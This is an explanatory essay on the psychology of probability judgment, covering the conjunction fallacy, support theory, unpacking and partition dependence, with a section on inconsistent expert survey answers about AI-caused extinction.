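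Kahneman thought that people comparing several items tend to judge by resemblance, whereas people judging a single item read it closely enough to notice the restriction in "and are". Hertwig pointed out that adding five fillers lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but barely changed the estimate for "and are". A researcher could therefore make the effect appear or disappear by choosing different fillers. Kahneman acknowledged that the experiments had found conditions in which people do not judge by resemblance, and Hertwig acknowledged that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect.

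The replication supports Kahneman on the disputed point. It used the arrangement in which the "and are" wording had removed the effect in 2001, but this time the estimate for bank tellers who are feminists was about twice the estimate for bank tellers. The two wordings produced nearly the same average estimate.

The replication also showed how much the effect depends on the description. In both studies, people also read about James, who had a bohemian childhood and dropped out of college to learn crafts in Asia. They estimated how many of 100 people like him were artists, Republicans, and Republicans who were also artists. In the replication, the estimates were 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans who were also artists, so there was no conjunction effect. The 2001 results for James varied between experiments. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James's description fit an artist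 less well than Linda's fit a feminist. Participants estimated that 36 of 100 people like James would be artists and that 58 of 100 women like Linda would be feminists.

### Evidential support

A more recent explanation is that people report how strongly the evidence supports a statement when they should report how probable it is. Evidence supports, or confirms, a statement if it makes the statement more probable. The philosopher Isaac Levi made a related argument in 1985, that a person ranking statements in the light of evidence could naturally be judging which ones the evidence makes most acceptable.

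Suppose 2% of all women Linda's age are bank tellers, and 20% of those are feminists, so 0.4% are feminist bank tellers. Suppose also that among women who fit her description, only 1% are bank tellers, but 80% of those are feminists, so 0.8% are feminist bank tellers. Learning the description then halves the probability that Linda is a bank teller and doubles the probability that she is a feminist bank teller. The description is therefore evidence against "bank teller" and for "feminist bank teller", even though she is still less likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller (0.8% compared with 1%).

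The support for the conjunction depends on the support for "bank teller" and on how much the description changes the share of feminists among bank tellers. With support measured as the new probability divided by the old one,

support for "A and B" = support for A × (new chance of B given A ÷ old chance of B given A)

In the example, this is 0.5 × (80% ÷ 20%) = 2. If the last factor is above 1, the evidence supports the conjunction more than it supports A alone. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, showed that the evidence in standard conjunction problems supports the conjunction in this way, whichever common measure of support one uses. They proposed that people typically assess support soundly but go wrong by giving those assessments as probabilities. Unlike Levi, they regard the answer as a fallacy.

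This explanation differs from the others in its predictions about which details cause the error. Linda almost certainly owns a coat, but her description doesn't make that any more likely. Adding "and owns a coat" to "bank teller" should therefore raise people's estimates a great deal if they average probabilities, but very little if they report support. *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Crupi and Russo, 2013) reports four studies that varied separately how probable the added detail seemed and how strongly the evidence supported it. Errors increased with the strength of the support, not with the probability of the detail. This is evidence against averaging and against explanations based on random error, which also imply that more probable details should cause more errors.

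Support is harder to separate from representativeness. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that a feature can be representative of a group because it is much more common there than elsewhere. In their example, 65% of students thought being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic, although 83% of another group thought voting Democratic was more common among actresses. Such a feature is also strong evidence that someone belongs to the group, so both explanations lead to the same ranking in Linda's case. Support has the advantage of an exact definition, which lets researchers work out in advance which details should produce the error.

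Schupbach tested the explanation in three experiments (*Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?*, 2012). He found cases that met the formal conditions for support but in which people tended not to commit the fallacy, and concluded that support is at best a weak cause of it. Tentori and Crupi replied in *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation* (2012) that his results, properly interpreted, did not undermine their proposal, and they presented new data. The 2013 studies are good evidence that support matters more than the probability of the added detail, but Schupbach's results suggest that support does not always produce the error.

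### From ranking errors to overestimates

Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged designing their problems to produce errors, so the results are a poor guide to how common such errors are elsewhere. The added detail in the Linda problem fits her description closely. The error becomes much less frequent when the added detail clashes with the other part of the compound event. People judged "is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" to be less probable than either part, even for a man whose description suggested that he would be bored by music. A forecast in which each step seems to explain the next is therefore more likely to produce this error than a list of unrelated conditions.

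Even when people make the error, their ranking doesn't show which of the two probabilities is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman saw the error as a symptom of a general tendency to overestimate events that fit a description, to underestimate events that don't, or both. As with the boxes of marbles, someone can commit the fallacy and still underestimate the conjunction, or obey the rule and greatly overestimate it.

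## Judging a compound event alone or beside its parts

People who chose between "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" saw both statements, but someone who reads a forecast or answers a survey usually sees only one. Psychologists call it joint evaluation when one person judges a compound event and its parts side by side, and separate evaluation when different people each judge only one of them. Tversky and Kahneman called these direct and indirect tests.

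An inconsistent probability estimate is hard to spot when it is given alone. Suppose an analyst gives a 15% chance that a company will lose its chief executive and then miss its profit target. That doesn't look wrong by itself, but if the analyst had also given a 10% chance that the company misses its target, the mistake would be easy to see.

Tversky and Kahneman doubted that even an expert could reliably catch such mistakes alone. The expert would have to check that no narrower event seems more likely than the one being judged, and that no broader event seems less likely. Doctors and political analysts normally concentrate on one event, and nothing prompts them to make these checks. Tversky and Kahneman therefore thought that having people judge events separately may give a more realistic view of everyday reasoning.

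Large conflicts between estimates can therefore go unnoticed. In one of their experiments, people estimated how many seven-letter words of a given form would appear in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4 for words ending in "ing", while another group's median was 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter. But every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second estimate should have been at least as high as the first. Making them consistent requires a correction by a factor of about three, or about six if half of the "n" words don't end in "ing", like "present".

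### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman ran a similar test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in the same year.

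The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the estimates, so one person who answers 10% doesn't outweigh many who answer 0.1%. The forecasters gave the narrower event more than three times the probability of the broader one. If half of suspensions would happen without an invasion of Poland, an estimate of 0.14% for the suspension implies 0.07% for both events together, and the forecasters' 0.47% was nearly seven times that.

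The same thing happened with two other pairs of events. Different people judged the outcome alone and the outcome with a cause.

| Outcome | Added cause | People | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
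| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise. An added cause should therefore matter most when it is plausible but doesn't come to mind by itself. They found the same pattern with motives for crimes. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, then ranked possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that finding also said he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did.

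As with Linda, these results don't show which estimate in each pair is wrong. Forecasters who judged the scenario may have overestimated it because it made a good story. Or those who judged only the suspension may have underestimated it because they didn't think of Poland, a relevant possibility that the scenario mentioned. This second explanation resembles unpacking, in which listing an event's specific forms raises its judged probability. Either way, no individual forecaster was incoherent, because nobody gave both estimates.

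### Why seeing both helped so little

Tversky and Kahneman expected joint evaluation to remove much of the error, because people would notice the overlap. To test this, they had some people rank the conjunction, its two parts and five unrelated statements about Linda. Others ranked the same five unrelated statements with either the conjunction or its parts. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is the most probable.

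| Group | Same list: bank teller | Same list: feminist bank teller | Separate lists: bank teller | Separate lists: feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates with no statistics | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Graduate and medical students with some statistics | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Doctoral students in decision science | 4.3 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Seeing both statements made almost no difference in any group. The same was true of the physicians who ranked symptoms. When both options were in one list, the average rank was 2.7 for the typical and atypical symptoms together and 4.6 for the atypical symptom alone. In separate lists, the averages were 2.8 and 4.3.

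In a shorter version with ratings from 1 to 9, seeing both statements may have made people favor the conjunction more. People who rated only one of the statements, after an unrelated one, gave an average of 3.3 to "bank teller" and 4.5 to the conjunction. People who rated both gave 3.5 and 5.6. Putting the statements together may have drawn attention to the only difference between them, the detail that fits Linda. The two versions weren't identical, so the comparison is rough.

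Sometimes people don't seem to notice that one event includes the other. Interviews suggested that only a few noticed this with the sequences of die rolls. When the list contained just the two statements about Linda, people generally did notice, but those without statistical training still didn't treat it as decisive. One of them accepted the conjunction rule and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Tversky and Kahneman compared such people to young children who expect the amount of water to stay the same when someone pours it into another glass, but are still convinced that the taller glass holds more.

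Joint evaluation worked better when people had to estimate every part. In the health survey problem, 65% of students made the error when they estimated only the percentage of men with heart attacks before the conjunction. The error rate fell to 31% among students who also estimated the percentage of men over 55 first. In Nilsson and colleagues' study, students' estimates for pairs of marbles were also less inflated when their estimates for the single boxes stayed on the screen.

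### Judging the parts first

The health survey has a correct answer that someone could look up. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Naive probability*, studied unique events, for which no single set of past cases gives a definitive frequency. They paired events such as the use of a nuclear weapon in a terrorist attack within ten years and a substantial decrease in terrorist activity over the same period. In their first experiment, 42 people estimated the chance of each event and of both together for 16 pairs. The questions appeared one at a time, and the compound event came first, last or between its parts.

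For each pair, the researchers checked whether the three estimates could all be true together. A set could fail because the estimate for the conjunction was too high or too low. They also counted how often that estimate was within 12.5 percentage points of the product of the other two.

| Position of the compound event | Incoherent sets | Conjunction close to the product | Average estimate for the conjunction |
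|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 25% | 30% |
| Between the parts | 49% to 51% | 26% to 30% | 27% to 28% |
| Last | 46% | 42% | 29% |

Judging the parts first made people more coherent, but nearly half of the sets of estimates still broke the rules of probability. The average estimate for the compound event barely changed, while the average for the parts was 36.5% when the compound event came first and 39.5% when it came last. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from higher estimates for the parts, although these differences are small.

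The increase in multiplying didn't clearly improve accuracy either. The researchers had chosen pairs in which one event made the other more or less likely, so multiplying the two probabilities gave a coherent but wrong answer.

People also judged the conjunction faster when they had already judged its parts. Khemlani and colleagues had predicted this from a theory in which an intuitive mental process settles on a rough compromise between the parts and a deliberate one does arithmetic, which is easier with numbers for the parts. Consistent with the compromise, 28 of the 42 people gave conjunctions an estimate between those of the two parts at least half the time. The faster answers are weaker evidence for the theory, because anyone who has just thought about two events will need less time to think about them together.

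A second experiment, with 41 people and questions of the form "A or B, or both", gives more reason for doubt. People again answered faster when the compound event came last, but their answers were no more coherent. Their sets of answers were incoherent 62% of the time when the compound event came first and 69% when it came last, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their average estimate for the compound event was 43%, barely more than the 41% they gave one of its parts.

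In a third experiment, 43 people estimated the chance of A, of B given A, and of B. Only 24% of these sets of estimates were incoherent, partly because multiplying the chance of A by a conditional probability can never give a result above the chance of A. But when people then estimated the chance of A given B, their answers had almost no relation to the figure their first three estimates implied. So people can give coherent answers to a few questions without having coherent beliefs behind them.

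### Two questions about human extinction

Surveys often divide questions among respondents to keep the questionnaire short, which is a form of separate evaluation. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has done this with two questions in which one event includes the other. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Grace (2022), who led the survey, wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that an older question about "extremely bad" outcomes now seemed ambiguous, so she added two that explicitly mentioned human extinction.

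One question was about the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The other was about the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. People might also deliberately use AI to build a devastating weapon, for example. The probability of a catastrophe from loss of control therefore can't be higher than that of a catastrophe from AI in general.

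The answers went the other way in 2022 and again in a larger survey the next year, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| Survey | Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

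The comparison depends on the two groups being alike. AI Impacts assigned the 2022 questions at random, and in 2023 it again gave each person only one of the extinction questions. Comparing different surveys is much less informative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the general one. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% range. The paper attributes the difference from the AI researchers' answers partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes in the wording and answer format.

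Grace initially suspected that the 2022 result might have arisen by chance, because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. This was reasonable at the time. The means differed by 4.8 points, and given how widely the answers varied, a gap that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. In 2023 the gap was smaller, at 3.2 points, but the groups were much larger, and such a gap would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

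Rounding explains why the medians look so far apart. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 5% and 10% are adjacent choices. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on which extinction question they saw. The highest share must belong to the question about control, the only one with a median of 10%. If 2% of the people asked that question had answered 5% instead of 10%, its median would have fallen below 10%. The 2023 means differ by about a fifth, which is a better measure of the gap than the twofold difference in medians. But rounding affects both questions, so it can't explain why the narrower event has the higher mean.

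The remaining explanation is the wording. "Inability to control" describes how the catastrophe would happen, as the invasion of Poland did for the break in relations, while "AI advances" suggests no particular story. If that detail raised the estimates, the result is an ordinary conjunction error. But some researchers may have taken the inability to control AI as given and estimated the conditional probability of extinction, which can be higher without any error. Others may have read "AI advances" as technical progress directly causing a catastrophe, and left out some of the ways people could lose control. Nobody answered both questions, so we can't use the results to distinguish these explanations.

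Answers to another 2023 question give some support to the idea that causes matter. This one added "within the next 100 years" to the general question, which also narrows the event but doesn't suggest how it might happen. The mean was slightly lower than for the general question, at 14.4% compared with 16.2%, and the median was 5% for both. The difference in means could be due to chance.

The same survey shows that putting related questions in one questionnaire isn't enough to make the answers agree. Respondents answered one extinction question and also estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, an average probability of 9%, well below the averages for extinction or disempowerment. The two answers don't strictly conflict, because a less capable AI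 might also cause a catastrophe. The format may also have lowered the 9% figure, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes. But someone who compared the two answers might well have changed one of them.

Questions about automation produced a bigger gap. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the dates should be close. People asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Full automation requires automating all of these, so thinking about some of the hardest ones first may have made it seem further away. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility but don't know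 what caused the gap. The wording also differed, since only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

### Asking before, after or without the steps

A survey on the probability of a compound event has to either ask only for the overall figure or ask about the steps too, in some order. Asking only for the overall figure is quickest, but it gives respondents nothing to check their answer against. A survey can partly make up for this by giving a random half of the respondents a broader or narrower version of the question. Comparing the two halves shows whether the group's answers conflict, though not which answer is wrong.

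Asking only for the steps has the same weakness. Any probability for A is consistent with any probability for B given A, so even badly mistaken estimates of the steps will be coherent. Only a separate estimate of the whole can reveal a conflict. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises also gave such an estimate, and it differed from the one their steps implied.

People who estimate the whole event after its steps are more likely to give coherent estimates, as in the first experiment by Khemlani and colleagues. But they are also more likely to multiply their estimates for the steps, so their overall figure may mostly repeat the step-by-step estimate, including its mistakes. Agreement between the two figures is then weak evidence that either is right. Someone who wants two reasonably independent estimates should ask for the overall figure first.

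People who give the overall figure first may then choose steps that fit it. Researchers can measure this effect by asking half of the respondents for the overall figure first and the other half for the steps first. They can then show each person the overall figure and the product of the steps, and ask which one they want to change. The original answers are worth keeping, because the person may change the more accurate one.

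## Support theory: how spelling out an event changes its probability

The forecasters in Istanbul who judged only a break in diplomatic relations may have given it a low probability because they thought of few ways it could happen. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler built a general theory around this possibility. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

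People tend to give "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" a higher probability than "death due to an accident", though both descriptions cover exactly the same deaths. Listing an event's specific forms in this way is called unpacking. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) compare the effect to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases on a more detailed map.

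### The formula

In support theory, the judged probability that A is true, when the only alternative is B, is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A), the support for A, is the strength of the evidence for A that comes to mind. It differs from the evidential support in the Linda problem, which measures how much a piece of evidence changes a probability. The probability depends only on the ratio of the two supports, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The formula also implies that P(A rather than B) and P(B rather than A) add to 100%.

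Suppose someone unpacks A into "B or C", where B and C are specific forms of A that can't both happen and that together cover every case of A. Tversky and Koehler's main assumption was that the general description A never gets more support than the list "B or C", and that the list's support equals the support for B plus the support for C. Unpacking can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and can make those they already knew about seem more important.

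In 1997 Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed the second assumption, because people often give the list less support than its parts get separately. The inequality became:

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

They suggested that people may merge the list back into one general category, or start from one item and add too little for the others. In the second case, people make the same mistake as in the marble gambles, where they adjusted too little from the chance of a single draw.

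Suppose different people judge the chance that a parcel will arrive late, and each person answers one of the questions below. The support values are invented.

| Description | Support for it | Support for the alternative | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Late because of bad weather, a strike or anything else | 26 | 60 | 30% |
| Late because of bad weather | 12 | 68 | 15% |
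| Late because of a strike | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Late because of anything else | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |

The last three probabilities add up to 37.5%, although together they describe the same event as the first row. This is an example of subadditivity, where the judged probability of the whole is less than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts. Part of the difference arises because people give too little weight to some of the alternatives to each cause. The alternative to "late because of bad weather" includes parcels that a strike delays, but people think mainly of parcels that arrive on time. If they gave full weight to every other possibility, the support for this alternative would be 60 + 8 + 10 = 78 instead of 68, and the judged chance of a delay from bad weather would be 13% instead of 15%.

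The theory doesn't say which of these answers is closest to the truth.

### Causes of death and cars that won't start

Tversky and Koehler tested this with causes of death in the United States. On average, people put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58%. Other people gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for any other natural cause, which add up to 73%. Both totals were too low, since more than 90% of American deaths at the time were from natural causes, but the sum was closer. The gap between the whole and its parts was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, much as asking for counts reduced errors in the Linda problem.

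People might have raised their estimates because they thought a researcher would only ask about a cause that was fairly common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Everyone knew the number was random, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

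Earlier work on fault trees had found a similar effect. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that won't start, with six named branches, such as a weak battery or a faulty ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

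People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Other people saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to these causes, so the second should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. In another version, which left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, people should have assigned 61% but assigned 23%. Car mechanics made a smaller version of the same mistake. When the researchers removed three branches, the mechanics increased "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. Splitting a branch in two also made its causes seem more important.

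Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for this. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so count ignition faults as battery faults (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). A mechanic knows that ignition systems fail, so forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

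### Doctors' estimates

Redelmeier and colleagues tested support theory on doctors and medical students. In one experiment, 59 junior doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old actress with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that their estimates should add up to 100%.

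Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the same set of possibilities, some of them now named, a total of 69%. The extra probability came largely from gastroenteritis, whose average fell from 31% to 16%. Appendicitis is a common cause of pain in that part of the body, and most doctors would surely have recognised this if asked.

Another experiment used outcomes that nobody could have forgotten. In it, 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes.

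| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these has to happen, but the estimates add up to 164%. Each estimate was also higher than the frequency in the medical literature. The physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint that their own outcome was likely. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the result to people focusing on the outcome described to them and giving it too much weight relative to the undescribed alternatives.

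When there are only two possible outcomes, support theory predicts that their estimated probabilities will add up to 100%. If people simply overestimated whatever they were asked about, the total would be higher. To test this, the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive his stay in hospital, and their estimates averaged 78%. The other half judged the chance that he would die, and their estimates averaged 21%, for a total of 99%. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a different model that predicts the same pattern. In this model, people base each estimate on a limited number of mental samples and adjust it towards 50%, so the excess over 100% grows with the number of parts and disappears when there are only two.

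Unpacking also affected medical recommendations. Another 148 students read the same facts about a woman with a fever, a headache and lupus, an immune disease, and all knew that many diagnoses were possible. When sinusitis was the only diagnosis named, 20% recommended a brain scan. When the list also named four conditions that were more serious, 32% recommended the scan.

Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, found similar errors among 86 Dutch family doctors, who marked the probability of each diagnosis on a separate scale. Three of their 15 cases listed several possible diagnoses. In all three, the estimates added up to more than 100%, and the total was higher when the list split "other" into specific diagnoses.

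### Experts imagining the future

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for the same effect in scenario planning, in which experts describe several possible futures in detail to avoid being surprised by events. In one exercise, he had specialists imagine different ways Canada might stay together or break up. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. In his 2005 book on expert political judgment, Tetlock reported that the effect was strongest among "foxes", his name for experts who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes usually made better forecasts, but they were also more willing to take each new scenario seriously, and the exercises did not make their forecasts more accurate.

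Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found something similar when experts looked back at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. For successive days of the crisis, the experts estimated how likely it was to end peacefully and how likely it was to end in violence. Some first divided the violent endings into types, such as conventional and nuclear war. These experts gave violence a higher probability than the others did, and for some days their estimates for peace and violence added up to more than 100%.

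Whether unpacking raises or lowers an estimate depends on whether someone unpacks the event or its alternative. In another experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches judged where a fictional missing person might be. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who considered scenarios in which the person was still inside. This difference could change where a rescue team looks.

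Scenario exercises can still help people prepare for surprises. But an expert who has just imagined six ways a country could collapse should be cautious about how likely collapse then seems, particularly if they haven't spent as long imagining how it might survive. A simple check is to see whether the probabilities of all the futures add up to 100%. Dividing each one by the total corrects the sum, but the estimates would still favor the future with the longest list of scenarios.

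### When spelling out an event lowers its probability

Support theory holds that unpacking a description can't reduce its support, but later experiments found that it can. In one, students gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Asthma is a poor example of a natural cause because few people die of it.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested whether the quality of the examples explains this. Their 162 students judged cases such as Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some estimated how likely she was to hate some types of pets. For others, the question named tarantulas, a typical example of a pet a child might hate, "or some other types of pets". For a third group, it named horses, an atypical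 example, instead of tarantulas. Across all the cases, estimates averaged 56% with no example, 57% with a typical example and 45% with an atypical one.

Two further groups memorised a list of words that included "tarantulas" or "horses" and then answered the general question. Both groups' estimates averaged 55%, so an example made little difference unless it was part of the event people were judging. The experiment had only seven usable cases, but *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) again found no effect from typical examples and lower estimates with atypical ones. These results contradict support theory, which Rottenstreich had helped to develop.

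Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people understand a general description through its typical examples. Mentioning one of these in the question adds nothing new, but mentioning an unusual example lowers people's estimates, because they sometimes average the support for the parts of a list instead of adding it. They may add when they think about how often things happen, and average when they judge by resemblance. In a 1999 experiment that Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe, people given a description of Linda thought she was more likely to be a journalist than to be "a journalist or a realtor". The pattern disappeared when people judged a randomly chosen American, for whom they had no description. Many of Carlson and Yates's students likewise ranked "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts.

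Psychologists call it superadditivity when people give the whole a higher probability than the sum of its parts. It can happen even with only two possibilities, for which support theory predicts a total of exactly 100%. In 1999, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked people about pairs of claims that few of them knew anything about, such as whether petrol or alcohol has the higher freezing point. Some people judged the chance that it was petrol, others the chance that it was alcohol, and the averages added up to less than 100%. People seem to notice that they have little reason to believe the claim in front of them, but not that they have just as little reason to believe the opposite.

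Giving a probability for each route to an outcome can also lower estimates. In experiments described in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024), participants learned that an outcome had a total probability of 58%. Those who also learned the much smaller probabilities of the separate routes to it judged the outcome less likely, on average. The effect came from people who did not mention the total when they explained their answers, and some of them had misunderstood what the small numbers meant. So a report that gives a series of small probabilities can make an outcome seem less likely than it is, even if it also gives the correct total.

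The experiments with doctors and fault trees used serious possibilities that people tend to undervalue when nobody mentions them. Listing strange or unlikely examples lowers the estimate instead. A list of ten far-fetched ways for a bank to fail might therefore make failure seem less likely than it would if people were asked about it without a list.

### The pull towards equal shares

An estimate can also change when the number of categories changes. Suppose an analyst divides 100% among three possible ranges for next year's sales. With no information, the natural starting point is a third for each range, or a quarter each if there are four. Psychologists call this an ignorance prior. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's estimates are biased towards equal shares. They suggest that people start from the ignorance prior and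 adjust too little for what they know. The resulting estimates depend on how someone happened to divide up the possibilities, which is called partition dependence.

Fox and Clemen found a smaller bias among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. They also argued that the explanations for the fault-tree results, such as forgotten causes and ambiguous branches, can't fully account for the bias. Removing three branches from a fault tree leaves four categories instead of seven, so the starting point for "all other problems", an equal share of the probability, rises from 14% to only 25%, far below the 47% or 61% that people should have given.

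The wording of a question can change how people divide up the possibilities. In experiments from 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities: it will or it won't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. On questions of this kind, 49% of people given the second wording gave every possibility an equal share, or one in seven for the hottest day, compared with 19% of those given the first. The effect remained when people had some relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter for a job candidate, people gave median chances of success of 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the wording that suggested more possibilities.

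Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these experiments with 603 people. They found the effect again in the job candidate question and most of the other probability questions, but it was weaker than in the original study. They found no consistent support for the earlier result that wording also changes which bets people choose. They call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*.

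Each step in a step-by-step estimate usually has two outcomes, so partition dependence pulls people's estimates towards 50%. As a rough illustration, suppose a forecaster's answer gives three-quarters of the weight to what they believe and one-quarter to 50%. If they believe a step has a 95% chance, they will answer 84%. For five such steps, the product falls from 77% to 41%, which is one reason for the multiple-stage fallacy. If the steps are unlikely, the bias raises the product instead. For five steps with a true chance of 20% each, the forecaster would answer 27.5% each, and the product would be about five times too high.

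The bias also affects a single estimate for the whole event. By the same rule, a person who believes a disaster has a 2% chance would answer 14% to a yes-or-no question about it. The rule is too crude for very rare events, since many people are willing to answer 1%, but it shows how the same bias can raise a whole-event estimate and lower a product of likely steps.

Each step in a chain needs a conditional probability, and people may rely on equal shares even more when estimating these. Fox and Levav argue in *Partition–Edit–Count* that people typically divide the possibilities into equally likely cases, remove those that new information rules out, and count the rest. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door from the other two. Most people think the two remaining doors are equally likely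 to have the prize, but the contestant's original door still has only a one-third chance. Similarly, a forecaster who assumes that the first three steps of a plan have succeeded could see two cases left for the fourth, success and failure, and estimate about 50% without considering what the earlier successes reveal.

### Listing routes and listing steps

People who recommend breaking a problem down often don't say whether they mean listing the routes to an outcome or the steps along one route. Routes are different ways an outcome can happen, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive routes add. The steps along a route must all happen, so their conditional probabilities multiply.

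Listing the different ways an event could happen usually raises the estimate, as in the parcel example, where "late" got 25% and the three separate causes got 37.5% in total. Listing the steps that must all happen and multiplying their probabilities usually lowers it. For example, someone might give a 10% chance to a strike that delays the parcel. Estimating step by step, they might give a 40% chance that workers vote to strike, a 60% chance that talks then fail, a 70% chance that the strike affects the right depot, a 60% chance that it lasts long enough and a 50% chance that no other carrier takes the parcel. The product is about 5%.

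Multiplying the steps' probabilities lowers the estimate here. Reading a list of steps without multiplying can raise it, as adding the invasion of Poland did in Istanbul.

One forecast often contains both kinds of list. Workers might vote to strike over pay, job cuts or safety. Thinking about each of these could raise the 40% estimate to 50%, which would raise the product to about 6%. Thinking of reasons to vote against a strike would lower both. The final figure therefore depends on how many routes the forecaster considers at each step, as well as on the number of steps.

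A forecaster who lists misuse by terrorists, loss of control and war between states as separate routes to AI catastrophe is likely to give it a higher probability than one who considers it as a whole. If the forecaster then divides loss of control into six things that must all go wrong, the estimate for that route is likely to fall. Listing what must go right for humanity to survive would tend to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe.

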